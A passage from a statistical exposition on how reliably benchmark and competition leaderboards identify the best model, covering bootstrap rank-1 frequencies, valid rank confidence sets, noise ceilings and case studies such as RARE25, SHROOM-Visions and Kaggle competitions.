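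Wiesenfarth and colleagues ranked 19 algorithms from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a contest on outlining organs and tumours in medical images, by the outcomes of pairwise significance tests. On a task with ten test cases, all 19 algorithms, including four that were clearly worse than the rest, came first in at least 13 of 1,000 resamples. In those resamples there were no significant differences between the algorithms, so all 19 tied for first.

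Rank-1 frequency also depends on which other models are on the list. Suppose a third model, A′, matches A except that each is right on one person the other gets wrong. A then beats A′ outright in only about 35% of draws, so its frequency of outright wins falls from 66% to at most 35%, even though its comparison with B has not changed. In a study of many variations on a few recipes, every model can have a low frequency because several versions of a good recipe are sharing first place. Adding up the frequencies within each recipe shows whether this is the case.

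### Removing one case at a time

Leave-one-case-out is a simpler check that removes each test case in turn and ranks the models on the rest. A test set of 56 people gives 56 new rankings.

These rankings are much more alike than bootstrap rankings. A leads B by two people, so it still leads by at least one whichever person we remove. A keeps first place in all 56 rankings, compared with 66% of bootstrap draws. Leave-one-case-out can show that a model's first place depends on a single case, but keeping first place in every ranking does not indicate that the model would win on a new test.

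### Medical imaging contests of 2015

*Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known measurements of winner stability. The researchers reviewed 150 contests with 549 tasks, where the median task had only 20 test cases. Contests seldom publish results for individual cases, so the researchers requested them from the organisers of all 14 segmentation contests held in 2015, and 13 supplied usable data. Of the 124 tasks in these contests, 56 met the criteria for inclusion, such as having enough algorithms and test cases.

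The algorithms were ranked on each task by three measures of how well a computer-drawn region matches one drawn by an expert. The Dice coefficient measures how much the two regions overlap. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from a point on one outline to the nearest point on the other, and its 95% variant ignores the largest 5% of these distances.

With 1,000 bootstrap samples per task, the winner stayed first in 21% of tasks (12 of 56) under the Dice coefficient, 11% (6) under the Hausdorff distance and 9% (5) under the 95% variant.

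With the Dice coefficient, most of the losing teams in a typical task had practically no chance of coming first. Across tasks, a median of 15% of the losing teams came first in at least 1% of draws, though in the most extreme task every losing team did.

The stability of the ranking also depended on how a contest combined the results. Ranking by the mean score was significantly more stable than ranking by the median. Averaging the scores and then ranking the algorithms was also more stable than ranking them on each case and averaging the ranks.

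*Is the winner really the best?*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that removing one case put another team first up to 16% of the time. In one task, 67% of the losing teams could take first place after a single case was removed. Such a small change should rarely affect a secure winner, so these victories must have depended on very small leads or on a few unusual cases.

The researchers also compared the bootstrap with significance tests. They found examples where the winner was significantly better than the runner-up but the ranking was still very unstable, and examples of the reverse. This may be because one case with an extreme score barely affects a rank-based test but can determine a ranking by mean scores.

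Missing results can also change the winner. Many contests ignore them, so a team can raise its average by not submitting its worst cases. If the losing teams had withheld every result with a Dice coefficient below 0.5, a quarter of the 419 losing algorithms would have come first. The table used for the bootstrap therefore needs an entry for every model on every case, and a missing prediction usually gets the worst possible score. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2024), a later catalogue of mistakes in this field, repeats the warning that a model may be named the winner by chance if the stability of the ranking is ignored.

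### What makes a first place secure

Between two models, stability depends on the size of the lead compared with its standard error. If the leader is ahead by a share $\delta$ of the cases and the two models differ on a share $d$ of them, then with ties shared equally it comes first in about

$$\Phi\!\left(\delta\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}\right)$$

of draws. In the 56-person example, $\delta$ is 0.036 and $d$ is 0.25, so the lead is only 0.53 standard errors.

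A leader also comes first less often when it has more close rivals. A leader that is 1.645 standard errors ahead of a single rival comes first in 95% of draws. With ten rivals, all equally far behind and with independent errors, it comes first in only about 75%, because any of them can outscore it by chance.

Two tasks from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon show the difference. On a task with many test cases and clear gaps between the best algorithms, Wiesenfarth and colleagues found that the leader came first in all 1,000 draws, although the runner-up sometimes shared first place. The ranking was far less stable on the task with ten test cases. Most algorithms scored almost perfectly and differed strongly on only three cases, so the ranking depended heavily on how often those three appeared in a draw. The leader still came first in most draws, but the runner-up did so in a substantial share,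 and the fifth-placed algorithm had a rank range of 4 to 13. Wiesenfarth and colleagues add that the bootstrap distribution may be a poor estimate with so few cases.

### RARE25: a leader that wins 60% of draws

Recent contests have begun to publish rank-1 frequencies. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes RARE25, a contest on finding early signs of cancer in images of the oesophagus, which eleven teams completed. The main score was the share of flagged images that show abnormal growth, with the threshold set so that the model finds 90% of all images with abnormal growth.

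On this score, the winning team, IMSY, came first in 60.0% of 1,000 draws, UT in 30.0% and Jmees-inc in 6.9%. The other eight teams together came first in about 3%. The results thus separate the top two or three teams from the rest, but not clearly from each other.

These draws are not ordinary bootstrap draws. The test set has 23,176 normal images and 3,232 abnormal ones, a much higher share of abnormal images than doctors see in routine check-ups. To imitate a realistic share, each draw keeps all the normal images and adds one abnormal image for every hundred normal ones, or about 232. This has several effects on the frequencies:

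- With 232 abnormal images instead of 3,232, the part of the noise that comes from them is almost four times as large as on the full test. IMSY's first place on the full test may be more secure than 60% suggests.
- The normal images never change, so the draws leave out the noise that comes from them.
- Jaspers and colleagues draw images instead of patients. If patients contributed several images each, the frequencies make the ranking look more stable than it is.

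Changing the share of abnormal images can change the winner. The area under the precision–recall curve, another score in the contest, combines the share of alarms that are correct at every possible threshold, and this share depends on how common abnormal images are. IMSY had the best value on the full test set but came first in almost none of the draws. UT came first in 58.0% of them, MEDAI in 40.2% and agaldran in 1.4%. The main score doesn't have this problem because it ranks models by their false alarms when each finds 90% of abnormal images, and that ranking doesn't depend on how common the disease is.

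### SHROOM-Visions: chances for neighbouring teams

A contest can publish the chance that each team would lose to the team just below it, instead of how often each team comes first. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for a contest on finding errors in texts that AI models write about images. The 27 teams could enter in four languages, each with about 1,200 test items. The table shows the five best teams in English, ranked by how well they located and classified the errors, with results from 25,000 draws.

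| Team | Score | Mean rank | 95% rank range | Chance that the next team does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TÜRKSAT | 0.433 | 2.9 | 1–10 | 45% |
| vroom-vroom | 0.425 | 3.1 | 1–9 | 45% |
| medusa | 0.417 | 3.7 | 1–12 | 32% |
| dynamos | 0.388 | 5.2 | 1–12 | 38% |
| champ | 0.372 | 6.5 | 1–15 | 40% |

A 50% chance would mean the two teams can't be told apart, so the order of the top three looks almost arbitrary. Vázquez and colleagues conclude that small differences on the leaderboard are not definitive evidence that one system is better.

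The ranges seem too wide for a test of this size. The contest includes a baseline that never marks errors. It scores 1 on items without errors and 0 on all others, so its overall score is the share of items without errors, which is 15.5% in English. With 1,200 items, a 95% interval for this share should run from about 13.5% to 17.5%. The published interval runs from 3% to 30%, which is about the width expected for a test with 30 items.

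If the same factor applies to the differences between teams, their true standard errors are six to seven times smaller. The chance that vroom-vroom beats TÜRKSAT would then fall from 45% to about 20%, and the chance that dynamos beats medusa from 32% to well below 1%. The order of the top two would still be uncertain, but medusa's lead over dynamos would be clear.

The chance that one team beats its neighbour in the ranking has an advantage over rank-1 frequencies, because adding a near-copy of the leader doesn't change the comparison between two other teams. However, it doesn't show how likely a team further down is to take first place.

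### Noah's Ark and subsampling without replacement

Some studies draw only part of the test set. In *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 42 language models on 899 questions from 261 academic fields. The leader, Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, answered 53.17% correctly, 3.25 points more than the runner-up. In a preliminary analysis, they drew 50%, 70% or 90% of the questions 1,000 times, keeping the mix of disciplines the same, and recorded how often the leader stayed first.

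They call this a bootstrap, but the results look like those of subsampling without replacement, where no question can appear twice. The two methods produce different amounts of variation. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single question's contribution to the difference between two models, the difference in a full bootstrap draw has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$ around its original value. For a subsample with a share $q$ of the questions, drawn without replacement, the variance is approximately

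$$\frac{\sigma^2}{qn}(1-q) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

The factor $1-q$ appears because a subsample that contains most of the test set can't differ much from it. At $q = 1$ every subsample is the original test set, so the leader always comes first.

| Share drawn | Leader stays first | Mean Kendall coefficient, top ten | Variance relative to a full bootstrap, without replacement | The same, with replacement |
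|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 0.89 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 70% | 98% | 0.93 | 0.43 | 1.43 |
| 90% | 100% | 0.97 | 0.11 | 1.11 |

If the questions were drawn with replacement, going from 50% to 90% of them would reduce the standard error by only a quarter, and the leader should still lose about 2% of the draws. The reported 100% therefore fits drawing without replacement better. In that case, only the 94% result is comparable with an ordinary rank-1 frequency, because drawing half the questions without replacement produces the same variance as a full bootstrap. The 98% and 100% results come from draws that vary much less than new test sets would. Leave-one-case-out draws vary least, with only $1/(n-1)$ times the variance of the bootstrap.

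A leader that stays first in 94% of comparable draws is quite stable, and far more stable than the leader in RARE25, but 94% is below the 97.5% that corresponds to a significant difference between two models. A 3.25-point lead that disappears in 6% of draws implies a standard error of about 2 points, so a lead would have to be nearly 4 points to be significant. Jin and colleagues warn that their benchmark can't distinguish models less than about 2 points apart, but that threshold seems too low, at least for the leading models.

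How often the leader comes first depends heavily on the size of the test. In the 56-person example, A led B by 3.6 points, slightly more than Gemini's lead, but came first in only 66% of draws.

### What resampling the test set leaves out

All these frequencies describe fixed predictions, so they leave out the variation between training runs. On a small test, this omission often makes little difference because the noise from the test cases is larger. On a large test, variation between training runs can be the main source of uncertainty. With 5,600 people and the proportions from the example, A would lead B in practically every draw. But if retraining typically shifts each model's accuracy by 3 points, a new version of A would beat a new version of B only about 80% of the time, even if the original versions were typical of their configurations. A rank-1 frequency near 100% can therefore support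 a claim about two trained models without settling which configuration is better.

In RARE25, the team sk combined ten models trained with different seeds and still reported that its performance was sensitive to the seed and to its data split. The 1,000 draws for the final ranking include none of this variation, because each team submitted one finished system.

The bootstrap only resamples the existing test images, so it also can't show how the ranking would change with a different population, such as patients at a hospital outside the test set. The public training images for RARE25 came from two Dutch hospitals, while twelve hospitals contributed to the validation and test images. UT had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.946 in cross-validation but 0.771 on a separate development set. The team attributed the drop to differences between hospitals and imaging conditions.

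SHROOM-Visions shows that such changes can affect the order of the models as well as their scores. Its test items include randomly chosen AI texts, AI texts preselected to contain a balanced mix of errors, and texts in which people deliberately inserted errors. In Chinese, the ranking on the texts with inserted errors had a Spearman coefficient of 0.89 with the ranking on the preselected texts, but only 0.58 with the ranking on the randomly chosen ones. A bootstrap within any one group would not have revealed this gap, and differences in sample size explain little of it, since each group has between 352 and 458 items.

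## Near-ties and valid intervals for ranks

A model can rank first in 90% of bootstrap draws even if the top models are equally good. Each draw adds new noise to scores that already contain some, and the leader's observed margin is usually partly due to chance. The rank-1 frequency is therefore not the probability that the model is truly the best.

### Two equally good models

Suppose A and B have the same true accuracy, and the difference between their test scores has a standard error of $s$. On a given test set A leads by $sZ$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable and a negative value means that B leads. The leads in the bootstrap draws scatter around $sZ$ with the same standard error, so A comes first in a share

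$$f = \Phi\!\left(\frac{sZ}{s}\right) = \Phi(Z)$$

of the draws. Since $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of $Z$, $f$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The right answer would be 50%, because A would win half of all new tests. Instead, one of the two models exceeds 90% on one test set in five and 70% on three in five, and the winner's frequency averages 75%. A lead of two people in 56, which gave A first place in 70% of draws, is therefore an ordinary result for two equal models.

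The probability that A is truly better also depends on how large true differences tend to be. Suppose that, among models of this kind, they follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $t$. If A leads by $z$ standard errors, the probability that it is better is

$$\Phi\!\left(z\sqrt{\frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2}}\right).$$

With $s$ at 6 points and $t$ at 2 points, a rank-1 frequency of 90% corresponds to a probability of only 66%. The two numbers agree only if true differences are usually much larger than the noise, which is unlikely for variants of the same recipe.

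### Hall and Miller's result

Hall and Miller (2009) proved in *Using the Bootstrap to Quantify the Authority of an Empirical Ranking* that the same problem affects longer lists. As the test grows, a good estimate of how a model's rank varies from test to test should approach the true distribution. If some models are tied, the bootstrap estimate does not converge, and its limit still depends on the particular sample. More test cases don't help because the noise in the observed scores and the noise that the bootstrap adds shrink at the same rate.

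Near-ties, where the true gap is no larger than the noise of the test, cause the same failure. The bootstrap works when every gap is many standard errors wide, but in that case there is little doubt about the ranking anyway.

Hall and Miller illustrate the error with five tied items, one of which scored one standard error above its true value while the others scored exactly their true values. The lucky item's true average rank is 3, but its average bootstrap rank is 1.95. The variance of its rank also falls from 2 to 1.4, so the bootstrap misplaces the item and understates the uncertainty in its rank. The item would come first in about half the bootstrap draws instead of a fifth.

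In large samples, the bootstrap still correctly identifies which ranks are possible, even though it gets their frequencies wrong. In long lists of closely spaced items, its rank ranges have the right order of magnitude but are off by a constant factor.

The theorem assumes a separate sample for each item, whereas models on a benchmark share their test cases. The calculation for A and B doesn't need this assumption, because $s$ can be the standard error of a paired difference. Hall and Miller recommend resampling each variable separately for genetic data, but that advice is for weakly dependent variables. Models' results on a benchmark are usually more strongly dependent, so each resample should use the same test cases for every model.

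### Smaller resamples

The m-out-of-n bootstrap draws only $m$ of the $n$ test cases, with replacement. This makes the added noise larger than the noise already in the scores, so a lucky lead matters less. For two models whose observed difference is $z$ standard errors, the frequency becomes

$$f = \Phi\!\left(z\sqrt{m/n}\right).$$

The table compares a pair of equal models with a pair in which one model has a true lead of 2.5 standard errors, so it would win 99.4% of new tests.

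| Share of cases drawn | Equal models: chance that one exceeds 90% | True lead of 2.5 standard errors: typical frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 99% |
| 50% | 7% | 96% |
| 25% | 1% | 89% |
| 10% | under 0.01% | 79% |

Smaller resamples remove false confidence about ties but also hide real differences. Hall and Miller show that the method gives the right distribution in the limit if $m$ grows without bound while $m/n$ shrinks to zero, and if each true gap is either much smaller than $1/\sqrt{n}$ or much larger than $1/\sqrt{m}$. The method can fail for gaps in between. On a 56-person test where models differ on 20% of cases, the standard error of a difference is 6 points for the full test and 10 points for resamples of 20 people. A gap of 5 or 10 points is therefore neither small enough nor large enough for their result to apply.

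The best $m$ is also hard to find. The error is roughly $C_1/m + C_2 m/n$, which is smallest at $m = \sqrt{C_1 n/C_2}$, but the constants are unknown. Hall and Miller suggest choosing $m$ so that the bootstrap's pairwise winning frequencies match their estimated true values as closely as possible. This requires shrinking the observed gaps by a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$. They acknowledge that other factors would be equally justified in theory, but found the choice of $m$ reasonably robust.

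They applied the method to 75 secondary schools in New South Wales, ranked by the share of final exams in which students earned a credit. The ordinary bootstrap gave 95% intervals that were more than 14 places wide on average. Using resamples with 35.5% of each school's exams made the intervals 58% wider on average, and the widest covered 81% of the possible ranks.

### Counting the models that are surely better or worse

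A different approach is to draw conclusions about pairs of models first and derive the ranks from them. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, describe a method of this kind by Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm, and provide it as an R package. For $p$ models it works as follows:

1. Estimate the difference between every two models and its standard error.
2. Put an interval around each difference, wide enough that in 95% of samples all the intervals contain the true differences at once.
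3. For each model, count the others that are surely better, because the whole interval is in their favour, and those that are surely worse.
4. If $b$ models are surely better and $w$ surely worse, the confidence set for the model's true rank runs from $b + 1$ to $p - w$.

If every interval contains its true value, all the counts are correct and every model's true rank lies in its set. The probability that any set misses its model's true rank is therefore at most 5%, even if some models are tied.

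Suppose five models, P to T, have the scores in the table, and the difference between any two has a standard error of 2 points. That is roughly the standard error for a test of 500 people if any two models differ on a fifth of them. Comparing every pair of models means making ten comparisons at once, so the intervals have to extend 2.73 standard errors either way instead of the usual 1.96. We can be confident that one model is better than another only if it leads by more than 5.5 points.

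| Model | Score | Surely better | Surely worse | Confidence set for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 82% | none | S, T | 1 to 3 |
| Q | 80% | none | S, T | 1 to 3 |
| R | 77% | none | T | 1 to 4 |
| S | 74% | P, Q | T | 3 to 4 |
| T | 68% | P, Q, R, S | none | 5 |

csranks finds the multiplier by simulation. It draws random noise with the same variances and correlations as the estimated scores, records the largest standardised difference in each draw, and takes the 95th percentile. This works in the presence of ties because the noise in a difference has nearly the same distribution whether the true difference is zero or not. Ranks, which do react abruptly to ties, enter only in the final count.

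A researcher interested in a single model can use a smaller multiplier, because only that model's four comparisons have to be right at once. For P it is 2.44, which lowers the required lead to 4.9 points and narrows P's set to ranks 1 and 2. This is valid only if the researcher chose P before seeing the ranking. A researcher who chose P because it came first needs the simultaneous sets.

### The models that may be best

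The simultaneous sets also show which models could be the true winner. The sets for P, Q and R all include rank 1, so the 95% confidence set for the best model contains those three. In general, a confidence set for the top $k$ contains every model that the data can't exclude from the top $k$. csranks derives it from the rank sets. According to Chetverikov and colleagues, a more direct method has produced smaller sets in simulations, but it takes more computation and the package doesn't include it.

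Keeping R is reasonable, even though the ordinary bootstrap would put it first in fewer than 1% of draws and P first in about 84%. R trails P by 2.5 standard errors, which would be significant if someone had picked just these two models in advance. But among five equally good models, at least one pair would be that far apart about 9% of the time.

### Guarantees for small samples

csranks relies on the scores being nearly normally distributed, which is doubtful on a test of 56 people. Exact methods replace this approximation with probabilities calculated for the actual sample size.

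*Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) does this for polls in which each respondent picks one party. It compares two parties by applying the same coin-toss calculation as McNemar's test to the respondents who picked either of them. It then uses Holm's procedure to correct for the number of comparisons. With $K$ comparisons, the procedure requires the smallest p-value to be at most $\alpha/K$, the next at most $\alpha/(K-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

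Exact sets are not always wider than approximate ones. For Greater Melbourne in the 2019 Australian Election Survey, the exact set for the Green Party contained only rank 4, while the bootstrap sets ran from rank 3 to rank 7. In some other territories the bootstrap sets were slightly smaller, and in the seven least populous territories the samples were too small for any method to produce informative sets.

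*Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (Chandra and Xie, December 2025) gives a more general method. It treats each observed score as a true score plus noise, so subtracting the noise would reveal the true ranking. Since the noise is unknown, Chandra and Xie simulate many sets of noise from its assumed distribution, keep those inside a region that contains the real noise with 95% probability, and collect the rankings compatible with them. To save computation, they also discard rankings that reverse more than a chosen share of the pairs in the observed order, which lowers the guarantee by the probability of discarding the true ranking. Their examples used limits from 2% to 20% of pairs.

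In a simulation with 16 populations and 100 observations from each, the method's 95% sets contained the true rank 98.3% of the time. The sets averaged 9.4 ranks in length, from about 7 at the ends of the list to 11 in the middle, so they left much of the order unresolved. In another simulation, in which the populations had unequal variances, coverage averaged 96.6% and never fell below 94.4%.

The guarantee requires a correct model of the noise and assumes that no two true scores are exactly equal, though they may be arbitrarily close. If a benchmark tests different configurations on the same cases, the model must also describe how their errors are related, which is rarely known.

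### Valid sets against the ordinary bootstrap

In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) compared bootstrap rank ranges with intervals from paired t-tests and Holm's correction. They simulated 10 or 30 models with known true scores, sometimes replacing a share of those scores with their average to create ties. Across all settings, the bootstrap ranges contained the true ranks 98.4% of the time without ties but only 66.1% with ties. The corrected intervals contained them 99.9% of the time without ties and 98.4% with ties.

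The next table shows the results for 30 models at the highest of three noise levels, with a 95% target. Width is the worst rank in the interval minus the best.

| Test cases | Ties | Corrected intervals: width | Coverage | Bootstrap: width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | 14.5 | 100% | 5.8 | 96% |
| 10 | yes | 16.5 | 99% | 9.0 | 57% |
| 200 | no | 2.6 | 100% | 1.5 | 99% |
| 200 | yes | 9.6 | 99% | 7.3 | 57% |

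With ties, the bootstrap's coverage stayed at 57% even with twenty times as many cases, as Hall and Miller's theorem would suggest. The criterion is strict, though, because if ten models share places 1 to 10, the interval for each model must contain all ten places.

The bootstrap does better in the rows without ties. With only ten cases, neighbouring models in that simulation were typically less than one standard error apart, yet the bootstrap ranges contained the true rank 96% of the time and were less than half as wide. They can be a fair guide to where a model stands in a long list of closely but evenly spaced models. But a researcher can't tell from the scores whether the true values are evenly spaced or clustered.

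### Fifteen language models on 57 subjects

The width of an interval also depends on what counts as an independent observation. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, studied this with 15 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They used 100 questions from each subject, each with 100 wordings of the prompt, for a total of 570,000 answers per model. The way these answers are grouped changes the standard error of the average difference between two models, but not the average difference itself.

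| Unit of the paired test | Number of units | What the result extends to | Rank intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 570,000 | These questions and wordings only | One rank per model |
| Prompt wording | 100 | New wordings | Similarly clear |
| Subject | 57 | New subjects | Overlapping |

With subjects as units, three different models could hold fourth place, because the models' relative performance varies more between subjects than between wordings. The smaller number of units does not explain this uncertainty, since the intervals stayed narrow with only 57 wordings. Treating all 570,000 answers as independent is the same mistake as resampling a patient's recordings one by one.

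An interval that contains only one rank can also separate models that differ too little to matter. When Neuhof and Benjamini required a lead of more than 2 percentage points, the intervals overlapped for all three units.

Many subjects contributed little to the ranking. In 27 of the 57 subjects, the intervals of at least 14 of the 15 models included a top-three rank. In virology, almost no model was distinguishable from the rest. Leaving out such subjects gives a clearer overall ranking, but using the same data to choose the subjects and rank the models would invalidate the intervals. The researchers therefore divided the permitted 5% error rate, using 30% of it to choose the subjects and 70% to rank the models.

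### Intervals for new tasks

*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* also predicts a model's rank on a task that isn't on the leaderboard yet. It computes a rank interval for the model on every existing task, then forms a new interval from a low quantile of the lower ends and a high quantile of the upper ends. If the new task comes from the same distribution as the old ones, this interval contains the model's true rank on it with a guaranteed probability.

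In the paper's applications, the guaranteed coverage is only 45%, because the task intervals may be wrong 5% of the time and the quantiles leave out up to another 50%. In simulations with the same quantiles, actual coverage ranged from 69% to 99%.

One application covers 44 models on the 51 datasets of TabArena, a benchmark for tabular data. Its scores come from three-fold cross-validation, repeated ten times on 34 datasets and three times on the other 17. The paired t-tests wrongly treat the 30 or 9 scores per dataset as independent. Nadeau and Bengio's correction would make the standard errors four times as large for 30 scores and 2.3 times as large for 9. The rank intervals for individual datasets are therefore probably too narrow, although the method for combining them is sound.

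### Are valid intervals too wide to be useful?

The main objection to these methods is that they often rule out almost no order of the models. This happens on a small test with many models. With 96 models, the method of paired tests and Holm's correction compares each model with 95 others and allows an error rate of 2.5% on each side, so the smallest p-value has to be below $0.025/95 = 0.00026$. Suppose two models differ on 11 of 56 people and one of them is right on all 11. If the models were equally good, the chance of that model being right on all 11 would be $1/2^{11} = 0.00049$, which is too large. If no two models differ on more than 11 people, every model's interval runs from 1 to 96.

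Some of this width comes from the method rather than the data. Holm's correction allows for any relation between the tests, and in the simulations the intervals covered the true ranks 98% to 100% of the time, above the required 95%. Methods such as csranks, which use the correlations between models, can give narrower intervals, but Neuhof and Benjamini warn that csranks is unsuitable for small samples.

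With enough data, valid intervals can be informative. The same researchers computed them for 45 language models that each had more than 2,000 comparisons on Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. The interval for the leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, contained only rank 1, and the runner-up's ran from 2 to 7. About half the intervals were identical to the ones Arena publishes, and most of the others were only one to three places wider.

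On a small test, the most effective remedy is to compare fewer models. Cross-validation can shortlist models without using the test set, so the correction needs to cover only those models. With five models instead of 96, the threshold for the first p-value rises to $0.025/4 = 0.00625$. A 10-to-1 split among 11 people is then enough, and a single pair of models picked in advance would need the same split.

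## Telling chance apart from overfitting and shifted data

On a small test, the data are compatible with many rankings, so a development ranking and an official-test ranking can differ widely by chance alone. They can also differ because of overfitting, when someone has tuned configurations to the particular cases in one of the two sets, or because of shift, a real difference between the populations the two sets were drawn from. The cause matters because the remedies differ. For example, a larger test set reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't remove a shift and only allows it to be measured more precisely.

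### The agreement that chance allows

Researchers can measure the effect of chance by splitting one dataset at random, ranking the configurations on each part and comparing the two rankings. Both parts come from the same population and nobody has tuned to either one in particular, so the rankings differ only by chance. Their average agreement over many such splits is the noise ceiling. If a development ranking and an official-test ranking agree about this closely, chance alone can explain their differences.

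The ceiling depends on the size of both parts. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 data tables that contain both text and numbers, derives this relationship. It treats the tables as a random sample from a larger population. The ideal ranking orders the models by their average performance over that population.

Suppose a benchmark puts a given pair of models in the right order with probability $p$. It contradicts the ideal ranking on that pair with probability $1-p$. A second benchmark of the same size contradicts the first one when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability $2p(1-p)$. The expected Kendall coefficients are therefore

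$$\mathbb{E}[\tau_{\text{ideal}}] = \operatorname{avg}(2p-1), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\tau_{\text{two}}] = \operatorname{avg}\big((2p-1)^2\big),$$

with the averages taken over all pairs of models. Since $2p-1$ lies between 0 and 1, its square is never larger. A single benchmark is thus closer, on average, to the ideal ranking than to another benchmark of its own size.

For any one pair of models, two benchmarks disagree with each other $2p$ times as often as one benchmark disagrees with the ideal ranking. This factor is about 1 for near-ties and about 2 for models that are far apart. Near-ties cause most of the disagreement, and if the gaps between models are spread evenly from zero upwards, the overall factor is $\sqrt{2}$. *STRABLE* also reports a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ for its own models.

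The rankings from two random halves of the benchmark, of 54 tables each, had a Kendall coefficient of about 0.86, so they ordered 7% of pairs differently. Extrapolating to two benchmarks of 108 tables gives about 0.90, and dividing the disagreement by $\sqrt{2}$ gives 0.93 for the agreement with the ideal ranking. These figures measure how well the ranking carries over to new tables of the same kind. A benchmark with one dataset needs the same calculation with test cases instead of tables.

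### A ceiling for two sets of different sizes

A development set and an official test usually differ in size. If they order a pair of systems correctly with probabilities $p$ and $q$, respectively, the expected Kendall coefficient is the average of $(2p-1)(2q-1)$ over all pairs. The noisier ranking can therefore keep the expected coefficient low even if the other is almost perfect.

The twenty models from the calculation of selection regret show how low agreement between the rankings can be when they differ only by noise. The models' true scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, with 2 points of noise in cross-validation and 4 on the official test. With only this noise, the two rankings should order 40% of pairs differently. The cross-validation ranking disagrees with the true order on 25% of pairs, and the official-test ranking on 35%. Someone who treated the official-test ranking as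 the true order would therefore conclude that cross-validation misorders 40% of pairs instead of 25%.

With only twenty models, the correlation between the two sets of scores also varies widely around its expected value of 0.32, and would fall between about −0.14 and 0.67 in 95% of such comparisons. Chance alone could therefore explain a correlation of zero. Reports of the ceiling should include this range as well as the average.

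For a real benchmark, researchers can find the range by imitating the official split within the development data:

1. Set aside at random as many development cases as the official test contains.
2. Rank the configurations by cross-validation on the remaining cases.
3. Train each configuration on those remaining cases, score it on the cases set aside and rank the results.
4. Compute the agreement between the two rankings, and repeat with new random splits.

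Retraining every configuration many times takes a lot of compute. A lighter version reuses the predictions from one cross-validation run and splits only the cases into two groups, but this leaves out most of the noise from training. Both versions have fewer development cases than the real comparison, so they can slightly underestimate the ceiling. They can also overestimate it if the researchers tuned the configurations on the whole development set, because the held-out cases then influenced the settings too.

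### Size-matched comparisons

*STRABLE* also uses random subsets to check whether the ranking changes between its eight fields of application, which include food and education. For each field, the researchers computed the Kendall coefficient between the ranking on that field's tables and the ranking on the full benchmark. They then did the same for 200 random sets with the same number of tables.

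Only the six food tables, with a coefficient of 0.27, fell below the 95% range of their random sets. Education was borderline at 0.54. With eight fields, at least one would fall below its range by chance about 18% of the time, so the food result is weak evidence on its own. The researchers' explanation is that the food tables contain product reviews with an unusually varied vocabulary.

The evidence for an effect of text length is much stronger. The Kendall coefficient between rankings on the third of tables with the fewest words per cell and the third with the most was only about 0.09. Judging by the benchmark's figures for 27 and 54 tables, rankings on two random sets of 36 tables should have a coefficient of a little over 0.8. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large, even though this was the lowest coefficient among the six table properties the researchers compared.

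Language-model benchmarks raise a similar question when two of them are supposed to test the same ability. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, describe a search tool that finds questions about a chosen ability in more than twenty sets of benchmarks. They ranked eight models on the questions it found and on an established benchmark for the same ability, and compared three averages of Kendall's coefficient over 50 random draws:

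- The main result is the agreement between the ranking on the retrieved questions and the ranking on an equally large random subset of the established benchmark.
- The ceiling is the agreement between a random subset of the established benchmark and the whole of it.
- A further check is the agreement between two random subsets of the established benchmark, both of the size of the retrieved set.

They measure divergence by subtracting the main result from the ceiling, which overstates it somewhat. The main result compares two small sets, whereas the ceiling compares a small set with a large one that contains it, so the divergence would usually be above zero even if the retrieved questions were a random sample from the established benchmark. The agreement between two small subsets is the fairer reference.

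The choice of reference made little difference here because the two were close for most abilities. Agreement with the retrieved questions was often much lower, and sometimes near zero or negative. But with only eight models, the Kendall coefficient of two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.29, so a low value for a single ability means little.

A result below the ceiling also doesn't show what caused it. Diddee and colleagues had to read the questions to find likely reasons. For knowledge of Hinduism, for example, the established benchmark has multiple-choice questions about the gods, while some of the retrieved questions ask the model to complete a text on how to study the religion.

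### Overfitting in 120 Kaggle competitions

Kaggle competitions are useful for studying overfitting because their design rules out most other explanations for a gap between public and private scores. Training noise can't cause such a gap, and most contests split the test data at random, so the data doesn't shift between the two parts. With a random split, the gap comes from chance, overfitting to the public part, or both. The public part is the only one on which participants get feedback during the contest.

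Roelofs and colleagues used this design in 2019 to study 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Their closest analysis covered the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy and had three steps.

They first plotted private against public accuracy for all submissions. If participants were overfitting on a large scale, public scores would keep rising while private scores levelled off. In 33 of the 34 competitions, the points instead lay close to the diagonal, where the two scores are equal. The exception was a competition on recognising surfaces from a robot's sensor data, and its organisers confirmed that the split was not properly random.

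The next check covered the 10% of submissions with the highest public accuracy, where overfitting should be worst. Among the four competitions with the most submissions, two still showed almost no gap. In the other two, public scores were about 1 percentage point too high in a contest on predicting insurance purchases and about 1 point too low in one on recognising spoken words. Overfitting can explain only the insurance result. Even without overfitting, some excess in public scores is normal in this group because of the winner's curse.

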